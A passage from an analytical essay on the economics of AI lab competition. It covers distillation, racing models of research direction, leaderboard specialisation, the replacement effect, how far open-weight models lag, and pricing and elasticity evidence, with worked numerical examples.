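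The best evidence from Azoulay and colleagues is the leak of Meta's model Llama. In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the model. About a week later, somebody posted its parameters on the internet forum 4chan, and within a month outsiders had produced a series of improved versions. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the leak hadn't given outsiders the other assets those companies used to sell their models. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with synthetic insulin, where assets such as brands and distribution have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant for two decades after the formulation patents expired.

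Rivals can distil a leading model by buying its answers and training a cheaper model on them. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a leader and a rival that does this. The copy is always worse than the original, but it costs less to make and can sell for less. Once the leader's price passes a certain level, further increases lead the rival to copy less, because a worse model can then win customers on price. The leader can respond by distilling its own model and selling the cheap version. If it can do so at low enough cost, it may drive the rival out of the market. In this case, imitation gives even the most capable lab a reason to work on a cheaper model.

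Not all complementary assets favour product work, which weakens the theory. Azoulay and colleagues list six for AI: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve models at scale, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model. Computing infrastructure and data are just as useful for training the next frontier model. Products at the top of the stack, such as ChatGPT Work, are also useful only if their underlying model can finish long tasks. According to Narayanan and Kapur, Nathan Lambert expects customers at the forefront of knowledge work to pay high premiums for products built on frontier models, while everyone else settles for open models. In that market, labs would sell products but compete for those high-paying customers partly through capability.

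Azoulay and colleagues saw one way the market might stay open, which was for a "rogue" technology giant to give its models away to strengthen its other businesses. They had Meta in mind. Xu and colleagues note that Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing downloadable weights. That makes Meta a less convincing candidate for the role than it was, but other companies still publish strong open models, so the pressure on prices remains.

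### A nearby rival and the value of extra capability

In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) ask whether the growth of AI will lead to more clean power or more burning of fossil fuels. The answer depends on how far developers want to scale up their models, so the paper also covers the case of two developers instead of one.

In the version with one developer, the developer chooses a capability level x between 0 and 1. The most that customers will pay rises in proportion to x^λ, and the computing power required rises in proportion to x^(1+α). If λ is at least as large as 1 + α, what customers will pay keeps up with energy use, and a developer with a big enough market chooses x = 1. If λ is smaller, the energy cost of adding capability eventually exceeds the extra revenue, and the developer may choose a lower x.

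Gui and Dai model two developers that each choose a capability level and then a price. In the model, competition can weaken the incentive to scale in two ways. The developers share the market, so each has less revenue available. Price competition can also make revenue less responsive to capability, so revenue grows more slowly as both developers scale up. Developers then give more weight to energy costs.

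The price formulas are the same as in the textbook model of vertical differentiation in the previous section, with x^λ replacing quality. Gui and Dai could solve for the capability choices only numerically, but the price formulas give a rough sense of the incentives. The table sets λ to 1, rescales capability so that the leader's is 100, and shows revenue per potential customer before subtracting computing costs.

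| Rival's capability | Leader's revenue | Leader's gain from one more unit of capability | Rival's revenue | Rival's gain from one more unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $25.00 | $0.25 | – | – |
| 50 | $16.33 | $0.28 | $2.04 | $0.01 |
| 90 | $4.16 | $0.39 | $0.94 | −$0.08 |

The argument works well for the lab that is behind. Its revenue is highest at four-sevenths (about 57 percent) of the leader's capability, and falls with each small improvement beyond that unless it can overtake the leader.

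The argument applies only partly to the leader. A rival with a capability of 90 cuts the leader's revenue by more than four-fifths, which could make the whole investment unprofitable. But the leader gains more than a monopolist would from one more unit of capability, because moving ahead eases the pressure on its prices. A leader that has already paid for most of its research programme therefore has more reason to increase capability further when a rival is close.

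Gui and Dai's own results are mixed too. In a market of moderate size, competition can restrain scaling enough for at least one developer to run entirely on renewable power. In a large market, both developers keep scaling on fossil power despite the competition. With parameters based on the United States, this happens once the value of the market at full capability passes $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai note that American AI investment reached about $286 billion in 2025. Investment is a doubtful measure of what customers will pay, since a race among labs could inflate it. But if the market is worth that much, competition does not hold scaling back in their model.

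Much depends on λ, which nobody has measured well. Gui and Dai's estimate for the United States is 3.46, compared with 2.47 for 1 + α, but each of their regional estimates of λ uses only three annual observations. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes the opposite about demand, that the price customers will pay rises less than proportionally with quality, consistent with diminishing returns. It accepts that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative could assume otherwise.

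### Crowded races favour quick projects

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that competition can pull firms away from valuable research even when they keep the full value of what they discover. Their example is a disease with no treatment. If neither a vaccine nor a drug exists yet, the vaccine is worth 10 to the firm that invents it and the drug is worth 6. Once one exists, fewer people need the other, so its value halves, to 5 for the vaccine or 3 for the drug. Inventing the vaccine first yields a total of 10 + 3 = 13, while inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11.

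But the drug is easier to invent. Suppose a firm working on the vaccine succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year, so working alone it would take a little over three years on average, and a firm working on the drug succeeds at a rate of 0.6 a year. The discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth for each year of waiting, is 0.1. After the first discovery, every firm switches to the remaining project, and each is equally likely to finish it first.

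Call the vaccine A and the drug B. Let λ now stand for a project's success rate, π₁ for its payoff if it comes first, N for the number of firms and r for the discount rate. P is the total value at the moment a project comes first, including the discounted value of the discovery still to come. All the firms will stay on the vaccine if

λ_A P_A ≥ λ_B P_B − [N(λ_B − λ_A) / (r + Nλ_A)] λ_A P_A + (N − 1)(λ_B π₁B − λ_A π₁A)

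Without its last term, which rivalry adds, this is the condition for the vaccine to be the better first project for society. The brackets contain the difference between the immediate payoffs a firm can expect per year from the two projects, which are 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for the drug and 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 for the vaccine. This difference of 0.6 is multiplied by the number of rivals.

| Firms | Left side | Right side without the racing term | Racing term | Firm's expected value if it stays on the vaccine | Firm's expected value if it alone switches to the drug |
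|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.83 | 2.89 | 0.60 | 5.47 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 2.83 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 3.90 |

With two firms, neither gains by switching from the vaccine to the drug if the other stays, but with three, a firm does gain by switching alone. The other two then do better by following, and all three end up working on the drug for an expected 3.32 each, less than the 3.85 each would expect if they all stayed with the vaccine. The vaccine is still the better first project for society, but each firm now has only a one-in-three chance of making the second discovery, so it cares more about making the first, whichever product that is.

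A boom affects the direction of research through the same mechanism. Higher payoffs attract new firms, and their arrival pushes every firm towards the quicker project. If the number of firms stayed the same, doubling every payoff would not change which project firms chose, because both would become twice as attractive.

Bryan and colleagues tested this on the first six months of Covid-19 research, before the main government subsidies for vaccines. Vaccines made up 46% of the projects that firms started before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% of those they started afterwards. Many of the later firms were small and inexperienced, but this explains only part of the drop. Among firms with a record in both vaccines and infectious diseases, the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% to 51%.

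The study then fitted a version of its model to the 347 projects to estimate how a planner would have assigned the same firms. The planner would have put 74% more firms on vaccines, about 140 instead of 81. In a separate comparison of new drugs with repurposed old ones, the planner would have put 17% more firms on novel compounds. Most of the vaccine gap arose because firms bear the full cost of a vaccine but earn only part of its value to society. When firms in the model earned that full value, 10.2% of the gap remained, or about six firms, which the study attributes to racing. For novel compounds, racing accounted for 34% of the gap.

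Expectations about rivals mattered more than that small remainder suggests. With the full social value on offer, about 134 firms would have chosen vaccines, but only 108 would have if the early firms had also known how many rivals were coming. All these numbers depend on the model, which includes a very imprecise estimate that a vaccine was worth about 40 times as much as another treatment. The model also assumes that vaccines would take as long to develop as they had in the past. At that pace, with so many firms trying, a vaccine would have been 95% likely within 700 days, whereas the first one to report late-stage trial results took 343.

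### Which AI project is the quick one?

In AI, the obvious counterpart to the vaccine is frontier capability. A lab can make its model cheaper to serve, or add a way to order groceries, within weeks and with little risk of failure, while a new frontier model takes longer and may perform worse than expected. On this reading, more competition would lead to more product work.

But scaling may be the quick project. Labs already know how to make models more capable by training them with more computing power, more data and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Narayanan and Kapur observe that the labs have adopted each of these methods at almost the same time. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the transformer may be a "dominant design", which an industry improves in small steps until it reaches a plateau. The slow and valuable project would then be a different kind of AI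 system, or perhaps laborious product work such as rebuilding a hospital's records around AI. Competition would push labs away from those projects and toward ever larger training runs. The argument would then support the case that competition favors frontier capability, as does Hopenhayn and Squintani's finding that rivals crowd into high-return research.

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, found two distortions in the research that firms choose. Firms race towards easy projects of lower value, but they also take on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the value. If rivals can copy a shopping feature in a month but need a year to match a new model, the second distortion pushes labs towards frontier models, even if the first pushes them towards the feature. The Covid estimates suggest that the share of value that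 firms can keep should get at least as much attention as the race, since most of the vaccine gap came from how small that share was.

The sign of the racing term would settle the matter. "Quick" in this model means offering a higher immediate payoff per month of effort, so a long project can count as quick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product feature takes two months and earns $50 million before rivals copy it, while the same staff and chips could produce a better model in six months that earns $300 million before rivals match it. The feature brings in $25 million per month and the model brings in $50 million. The racing term is then negative, and each additional rival makes labs less likely to leave the frontier. If the better model earned only $100 million before rivals matched it, the term would be positive and extra rivals would push labs towards features. To tell which case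 is closer to the truth, one would need to know how long each kind of work takes, how often it fails and how much it earns before rivals imitate it.

One would also need to know whether the two projects compete for the same demand, as a vaccine and a drug for the same disease do. A cheap model that satisfies most customers reduces what they will pay for a better one. A cheaper way of serving models raises the profit from the next model if the lab can use it there too, so the lab loses less by doing the quick work first.

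The most direct test would copy the Covid study and look at what labs did when new rivals arrived. Total research spending would not be enough, because it mixes larger training runs of a familiar kind with work on new methods. The quick project was scaling if labs responded with larger runs, or product work if they moved chips and staff into cheaper serving and new features.

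## The case that each lab's strengths decide its direction

In the contest formula, all labs are equal, but real labs differ in their strengths and existing products. Competition could therefore push one lab towards the frontier and another towards cheaper products.

### Two labs with different talents

Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen modelled competition between labs in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Each lab divides its investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics. Users compare its model with a rival's on each ability, and the lab weighs its share of wins against its spending. Labs can differ in how much ability they get for a given investment.

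The clearest example has two labs and two abilities, coding and mathematics, that count equally. If lab 1 invests x in an ability, its level is ln(1 + x) in coding but only ¼ ln(1 + x) in mathematics. For lab 2, the two formulas are swapped. Each extra unit of investment in an ability adds less than the one before. A lab that leads by d wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Winning every comparison is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs 1/18.

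Suppose each lab puts one unit into its stronger ability and nothing into the other. Lab 1 then leads in coding by ln 2, or about 0.69, and wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons. It wins one-third of those in mathematics. To see whether it should invest more, multiply the weight of the ability (½), the rate at which a bigger lead raises the chance of winning (⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9) and the rate at which investment raises the ability:

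Coding: ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18

Mathematics: ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36

Lab 1's last dollar of investment in coding returns exactly one dollar, while its first dollar in mathematics would return fifty cents, so it stays out of mathematics. Lab 2 stays out of coding for the same reason.

Raman, Fang and Chen work out only the case in the last row of this table. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Productivity in weaker ability (stronger = 1) | Spending on stronger ability | Spending on weaker ability | Wins in stronger ability |
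|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical labs) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| ¾ | 1.16 | 0.62 | 60% |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| ¼ | 1 | 0 | 67% |

With these numbers, a lab specialises completely once it is half as productive in one ability as in the other. Identical labs make identical models, and each spends two and a half times as much as a specialist. Even so, every lab in the table wins half of its comparisons overall.

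But labs with different strengths may still make similar models if most customers want the same thing. In another of the paper's examples, users give 65% of the weight to one ability. Two labs with very different methods each find their own way to supply it, and they end up with almost the same mix of abilities.

If we treat frontier capability as one "ability" in the model and a low price as the other, complete specialisation looks unlikely. In the example, a lab that invests nothing in an ability still wins a third of the comparisons, whereas a cheap model that cannot do the job will win hardly any customers. The second row, in which each lab favours its strength but invests in both abilities, is probably a better guide.

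### What the leaderboards show

The same study tested for these patterns in data from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The study used the eight categories available throughout that period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

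To isolate relative strengths, the analysis took each developer's highest-rated model and removed the effects of overall quality and the difficulty of each category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the remaining advantage or disadvantage had the same sign in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was persistently weaker in English than its overall rating implied, and the Canadian lab Cohere was stronger in creative writing. If each quarter's sign had been a coin toss, fewer than one combination would be expected to keep the same sign throughout. This comparison makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because a developer's best model can remain its best for more than one quarter. The other 75 combinations changed sign at least once, and the differences between developers grew at first and later shrank.

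The similarities between some developers are harder to explain by what each company sells. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on different kinds of customer, yet both companies' models were relatively good at following instructions and handling longer queries. Google's and Meta's models also resembled each other, with strengths in creative writing and long conversations and weaknesses in coding and mathematics. If a lab's customers decided what its models were good at, one would expect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to differ more.

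Developers also improved most where they were behind. When a developer replaced its best model, it typically improved by 4.8 points more in a category for every extra 10 points it had trailed the best rival there. A lab that trailed by 30 points in mathematics and 10 in coding would typically gain about 10 points more in mathematics than in coding. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases, and it was strongest among weaker models. Errors in the ratings can create this pattern, because a model with a score that is too low by chance leaves its successor more room to improve. But a check on individual votes suggested that such errors would account for only about 1 point of improvement per 10-point gap, and the 4.8 is already corrected for them.

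When the study separated a developer's own score from its best rival's, the developer's own weakness predicted more improvement, but a stronger rival did not. Diminishing returns explain this at least as well as pressure from rivals does, since a lab that has neglected mathematics will have easy gains left there whoever it competes with.

Meanwhile, the top of the rankings became crowded. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. Usage also spread across more companies on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The effective number of companies whose models customers used there rose 2.7 times from January 2025 to August 2026. This measure gives more weight to bigger shares, so four companies with 25% each count as four, but one with 70% and three with 10%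 each count as 1.9. Customers still cared about quality, as models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens.

Other evidence also suggests that customers choose different models for different jobs. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found that Anthropic received more than 60% of programming spending for most of the period studied, while role play accounted for over half of the tokens on open-weight models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that many applications used several models at once, and inferred that models differ both in overall quality and in which users or tasks they suit.

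None of this directly tests the choice between capability and product work. All eight LM Arena categories measure abilities, so the study does not show whether a lab specialised in low prices or long context. The "longer query" category measures the quality of answers to long questions, not how much text a model can take in. A lab could move half its researchers from training models to making inference cheaper and keep the same profile. The study also does not show that competition caused the patterns it found. OpenRouter carries only a small part of all AI use, and its data leaves out most use of ChatGPT and of models people run on their own machines.

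Specialisation also has limits if abilities tend to improve together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general factor explained about half the variation in benchmark scores. Only one other factor was distinguishable from noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on this second factor were relatively good at tasks that involve acting on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

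Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields and 0.79 between those from the same field, where 1 means identical rankings. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. If one kind of training raises every ability, labs have little to specialise in except the product side, but their strengths matter more if each ability needs its own data and training. Epoch AI treated the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second possibility.

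### What an incumbent has to lose

A lab's direction depends on its existing products as well as its strengths. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares a monopolist's incentive to invent with that of an inventor in a competitive industry. A better method replaces the monopolist's existing profit with a larger one, so the monopolist gains only the difference. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

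Suppose customers buy (10 − p) million units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $6 to supply. A monopolist charges $8, sells 2 million units and earns $4 million. Competing firms would charge $6, sell 4 million units and make no profit. An outside inventor with a cheaper method could license it to those firms and charge them for the saving.

| New cost per unit | Monopolist's gain | Outside inventor's gain | Ratio |
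|---|---|---|---|
| $5.80 | $0.41 million | $0.80 million | 1.95 |
| $2.00 | $12 million | $16 million | 1.33 |

In this model, a monopolist always has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does, but its relative disadvantage shrinks as the savings from the invention grow.

However, the outsider does well because it can license its method to the whole industry. A lab that keeps its serving methods secret can apply a saving only to its own sales, so the saving is worth more to a larger lab. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, proposed that the return on cost-cutting research therefore depends more on a firm's current output than the return on new products does. Matt Clancy, in *Big firms have different incentives*, gives the example of a process that saves $1 per car, which is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell 10,000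 cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million.

Arrow's result is also less certain for new products. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that a monopolist can keep part of its old profit by selling the old and new versions side by side and charging more to customers who care most about quality. AI labs do something similar when they offer cheap and expensive models together. The replacement effect holds firmly only if the new product makes the old one obsolete.

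### More labs, more routes to the same result

The number of rivals also affects whether labs pursue different approaches. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) begins with the US government's 1998 decision to block a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Officials worried less about research spending, most of which the government paid for, than about losing a different approach to innovation.

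In Letina's model, identical firms choose among several approaches to the same innovation. Each approach is equally likely to work, but only one will, and some cost more to pursue. Every firm that pursued the right approach gets the innovation, and the rest can no longer compete. Cheap approaches attract more firms, so an expensive one can be worth trying because fewer firms would share the reward.

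In an illustration with invented numbers, there are ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of working, and their costs rise from $1.5 million to $15 million in steps of $1.5 million. A firm that succeeds alone earns $100 million. If two firms succeed, they earn $40 million each, and if three do, $20 million each. If none succeeds, the firms keep selling the old product, which earns them $30 million each if there are two firms or $15 million each if there are three.

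With two firms, being the only one to back an approach is worth $7 million, which is 10% of the difference between $100 million and the $30 million in old profit the firm would lose. With three firms, it is worth $8.5 million because each has less old profit to lose. Joining one rival on an approach is worth $4 million, and joining two is worth $2 million. Firms back every approach that costs less than it is worth to them.

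| Market | Approaches that somebody tries | Duplicate projects | Total projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Three firms | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Three firms, fiercer price competition | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The last row assumes that price competition cuts earnings to $25 million each when two firms succeed, and to $5 million each when all three succeed or none does. Firms then earn little from a shared discovery, so they avoid duplicating one another's research. Letina shows more generally that adding firms never reduces variety or duplication and may increase both, while fiercer competition among the same firms increases variety and reduces duplication.

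Applied to AI, the model implies that a new lab would make some new attempts at the next advance and copy some that other labs are already making. These attempts could equally be training methods for a frontier model or ways to cut the cost of inference. The model implies a push toward product work only if cheaper or more useful products count as another way to win the same customers, and fewer labs are trying it.

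Two labs may go in different directions without either having a special talent for what it does. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) describes two identical firms that both invest in the cheap projects but divide the moderately expensive ones between them. One firm takes a project simply because the other has not. If labs divide their work the same way, either could have taken the other's place.

### Leaders, followers and Google

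The replacement effect can be large for a secure leader. If its current model earns 60 and the next one would earn 100, it gains only 40 from building the next one, while a challenger with no sales would gain the full 100. But a leader that expects a rival to make its current model worthless also gains the full 100, because it would lose the 60 anyway. If it thinks there is a one-half chance of this happening, it gains 70. For this reason, Arrow treated a temporary monopoly that new firms can challenge as closer to competition than to monopoly. The leading AI labs are mostly in this position because the top of the rankings is so crowded, so the replacement effect does little to weaken their incentive to build a better model.

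A leader may even invest more than its challengers. Suppose the leader earns 100 alone, but it and a rival would earn 30 each if the rival entered. Keeping the rival out is worth 70 to the leader, while entering is worth only 30 to the rival. Gilbert explains that this argument works best when research outcomes are fairly certain and the old product remains a good substitute for the new one. When success is uncertain and the new product makes the old one obsolete, challengers tend to invest more. A frontier model that only did the same tasks better would fit the first case, and one that could run a research programme unaided might fit the second.

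A follower has little existing profit to protect, and it gains less from cutting costs if it has few customers. Meta and SpaceXAI, which have the chips to compete, therefore have good reason to aim for a better model. A lab without the chips is better off selling something cheap and different, as in the economic model of quality discussed earlier. In some of the research races that Gilbert surveys, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up because the leader can always respond in time to stay ahead.

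An open-weight entrant may compete on capability only against other models that customers can download, and perhaps only against those of a similar size or cost. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers that compete on several leaderboards at once, such as one for all models and another for open-weight models only. A model with no chance of coming first overall can still be worth releasing if it might win a smaller category. The entrant also has no sales of a closed model to lose. OpenAI and Google do, which may be why the models they give away are smaller. A free model as good as their best would replace their paid products.

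Google's position is the hardest to interpret. It can spread any saving over an enormous number of users, and its large cut in the cost of serving Gemini fits Cohen and Klepper's argument. The replacement effect could also make it cautious about AI answers that leave less room for search advertising, although caution would achieve little if those users went to ChatGPT instead. But the complementary assets that make savings valuable to Google also make a better model valuable, since it could improve Search, office software and cloud services at once. Google has worked on both lower costs and better models, and someone who knew only its strengths could have predicted either choice.

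## How long a lead lasts and what customers pay for it

How much a lab gains from a frontier model depends on how long rivals take to match it and how much more customers pay for it in the meantime. A lab that stays ahead for a year can recover its costs with a modest premium, but one that leads for only two months needs either a large premium or customers who stay after rivals catch up.

### How long rivals take to catch up

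Imitation is easiest to see in open-weight models, because outsiders track them closely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a closed model on public sale scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

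Anthropic had less than three months alone at Kimi's level, however. The 93 days include 29 after Moonshot published the weights, so the lag at release was 64 days. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October, which was 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The 52-day lag matters most for revenue because customers could then buy access to a model with the same score from another company.

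Raschka's method tends to make lags look short. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model that barely beats one closed model is assigned the date of the next one, even if that next model is much better. Raschka notes that labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison, but uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability instead of a general score. In October 2026 the best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag differs from Raschka's figure partly because the models and dates differ, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. But the subject also matters, as Epoch AI found an average lag of four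 months in general capability between January and May 2026.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, suggests why open models' lag behind closed ones varies even within one subject. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, then the best open model, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

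AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on only a few simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. If the cause was planning, a leading lab may keep its advantage longest in extended, unsupervised work, which is also where many business customers want better models.

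The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on others like them, so the private benchmarks probably measure the lag more accurately.

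Researchers disagree on whether open models are falling further behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the lag was widest, at almost ten months, with DeepSeek's previous model in December 2024, and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. SemiAnalysis judged the same December model level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old. None of these estimates exceeds ten months, but a year-to-year change of two or three months could easily come from the choice of test.

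A leading lab's closest rivals are other closed labs, and they can catch up even faster. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that in September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that people rated above the original GPT-4 on the LM Arena leaderboard. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

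Those 16 labs had caught up with the original GPT-4, but not necessarily with OpenAI, which had released seven updates since. Its newest model still ranked first, with about a 55% chance of beating Google's in a given comparison and, by the leaderboard's formula, a 71% chance of beating the original GPT-4. Over the same 20 months, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of output by 92%, more than tripled the speed and let the model take in 16 times as much text. Competition in this period coincided with rapid progress on both capability and the product side.

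Korinek and Vipra also report that OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue after its technical lead had shrunk, so some of the reward for being first can evidently outlast the technical advantage.

### What customers pay for capability

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies prices and usage on OpenRouter and checks many of its findings against data on firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud. It measures capability with an index of eight benchmarks. To hold capability constant, it groups models into bands by score and tracks the price of the cheapest model in each band. The price of matching GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

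Customers used the savings to move to better models. The average price they paid during 2025 stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. In January, half of all tokens came from models that scored above 30 on the index, and by the end of the year, half came from models that scored above 44.

Closed labs encouraged this by often releasing a better version of a model at its predecessor's price. They seldom cut the price of an existing model. In a typical week, sellers changed the price of 1.8% of closed models and 5.5% of open ones. This looks more like competition over quality than a price war.

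Yet most customers bought models less capable than the best available. In December 2025, when the top model scored above 70, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. The models used for programming had an average score of 51, while those used for translation averaged 32. Better translation models existed, but few users seem to have thought them worth the price.

The premium for a better model was moderate. Each additional point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, and ten points with a price about 48% higher. But capability by itself accounted for only a tenth of the variation in prices. Whether a model was open mattered much more. At the same score, open models cost about 87% less than closed ones, yet their share of tokens was only 25% in January 2025. That share rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December.

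Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why customers pay so much more for a closed model than for an open one with the same score. The index may miss real differences in capability, in which case the premium is partly a reward for frontier work. Or customers may care about brand, privacy and support, in which case the premium rewards things a lab could offer without being ahead.

More recent figures suggest that the discount depends heavily on the open model. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price was half that of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, when Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's current index and Opus 58. In *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, 송 (2026) found Kimi 2.8 times cheaper per finished task, at $2.11, though slower. AISI made a stricter comparison, using only tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6,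 a 60% discount, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 98% discount.

The AI newsletter Interconnects explains how high premiums and collapsing prices can coexist. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply. The best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible, and some people keep paying for those. A lab with a lead can therefore charge a premium only for tasks that cheaper models still do badly, and it needs new ones as cheaper models catch up.

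### How quickly customers move

The commodity argument depends on customers leaving as soon as somebody offers the same thing for less. Demirer and colleagues tested something close to this by estimating a price elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Several companies often sell access to the same model, so the researchers compared day-to-day changes in those companies' prices and sales. Differences in capability could not explain the result because the model was the same.

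The elasticity was just above one. If it is 1.1, a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and takes in about 1% more revenue, but its profit falls because it also has to serve the extra tokens. A lab that finds a cheaper way to run its model would therefore earn more in the short run by leaving its price unchanged.

An elasticity of 1.1 cannot hold for long. The price that maximises profit is ε/(ε − 1) times the cost of serving a customer, where ε is the elasticity, so here it would be eleven times cost. More than 20 companies sell access to some open models, and one of them would surely undercut such a price. Customers probably respond more to price changes over months than over days. Demirer and colleagues also warn that they could not fully separate the effect of prices on sales from other influences on both.

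On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, which suggests they were experimenting with other models and had not yet divided their work between suppliers.

Fradkin found that when customers adopt a new model on OpenRouter, its usage rises fast and settles within weeks. This quick adoption helps a lab profit from even a short lead, but it helps the next leader just as much. The ten most popular models in December 2025 supplied about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed that February.

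Much of this turnover was between models from the same company. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mostly from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on usage of other labs' models. Since the new version often costs the same as the old one, such a release brings in little extra money unless customers also use it more. It may be valuable mainly because it keeps them from leaving. But the leading lab also changed. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at 50% early in 2025, and by the middle of the year Google led with just over 40%.

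OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build applications, and the service makes switching unusually easy. A bank that has spent six months approving one supplier would switch more slowly.

### When a better model is worth ten times the price

*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Amazon chose the test and has a model to promote, but the figures help show when a customer should pay for the better model.

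Let a run of Opus cost 1, so that a run of Ergo costs 0.1. Let F be the cost of a failure, including the time somebody spends finding and repairing the damage. Ergo fails 35% of the time and Opus fails 15% of the time, so the expected cost per task is

Ergo: 0.1 + 0.35F

Opus: 1 + 0.15F

The two models cost the same overall when 0.2F = 0.9, or F = 4.5. If a run of Opus costs $2, Opus is the better choice once a failure costs more than $9, which is nine minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. So for much professional work, the model with the higher price costs less once failures are counted.

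But the customer can also try Ergo first and call Opus only when Ergo fails. If checking Ergo's work costs nothing and Opus can do everything Ergo can, the customer pays 0.1 for every task and 1 more for each of the 35% that Ergo fails. 15% of tasks still fail, so the expected cost per task is 0.45 + 0.15F.

| Method | F = 1 | F = 4.5 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo only | 0.45 | 1.68 | 3.60 |
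| Opus only | 1.15 | 1.68 | 2.50 |
| Ergo first, then Opus if it fails | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.95 |

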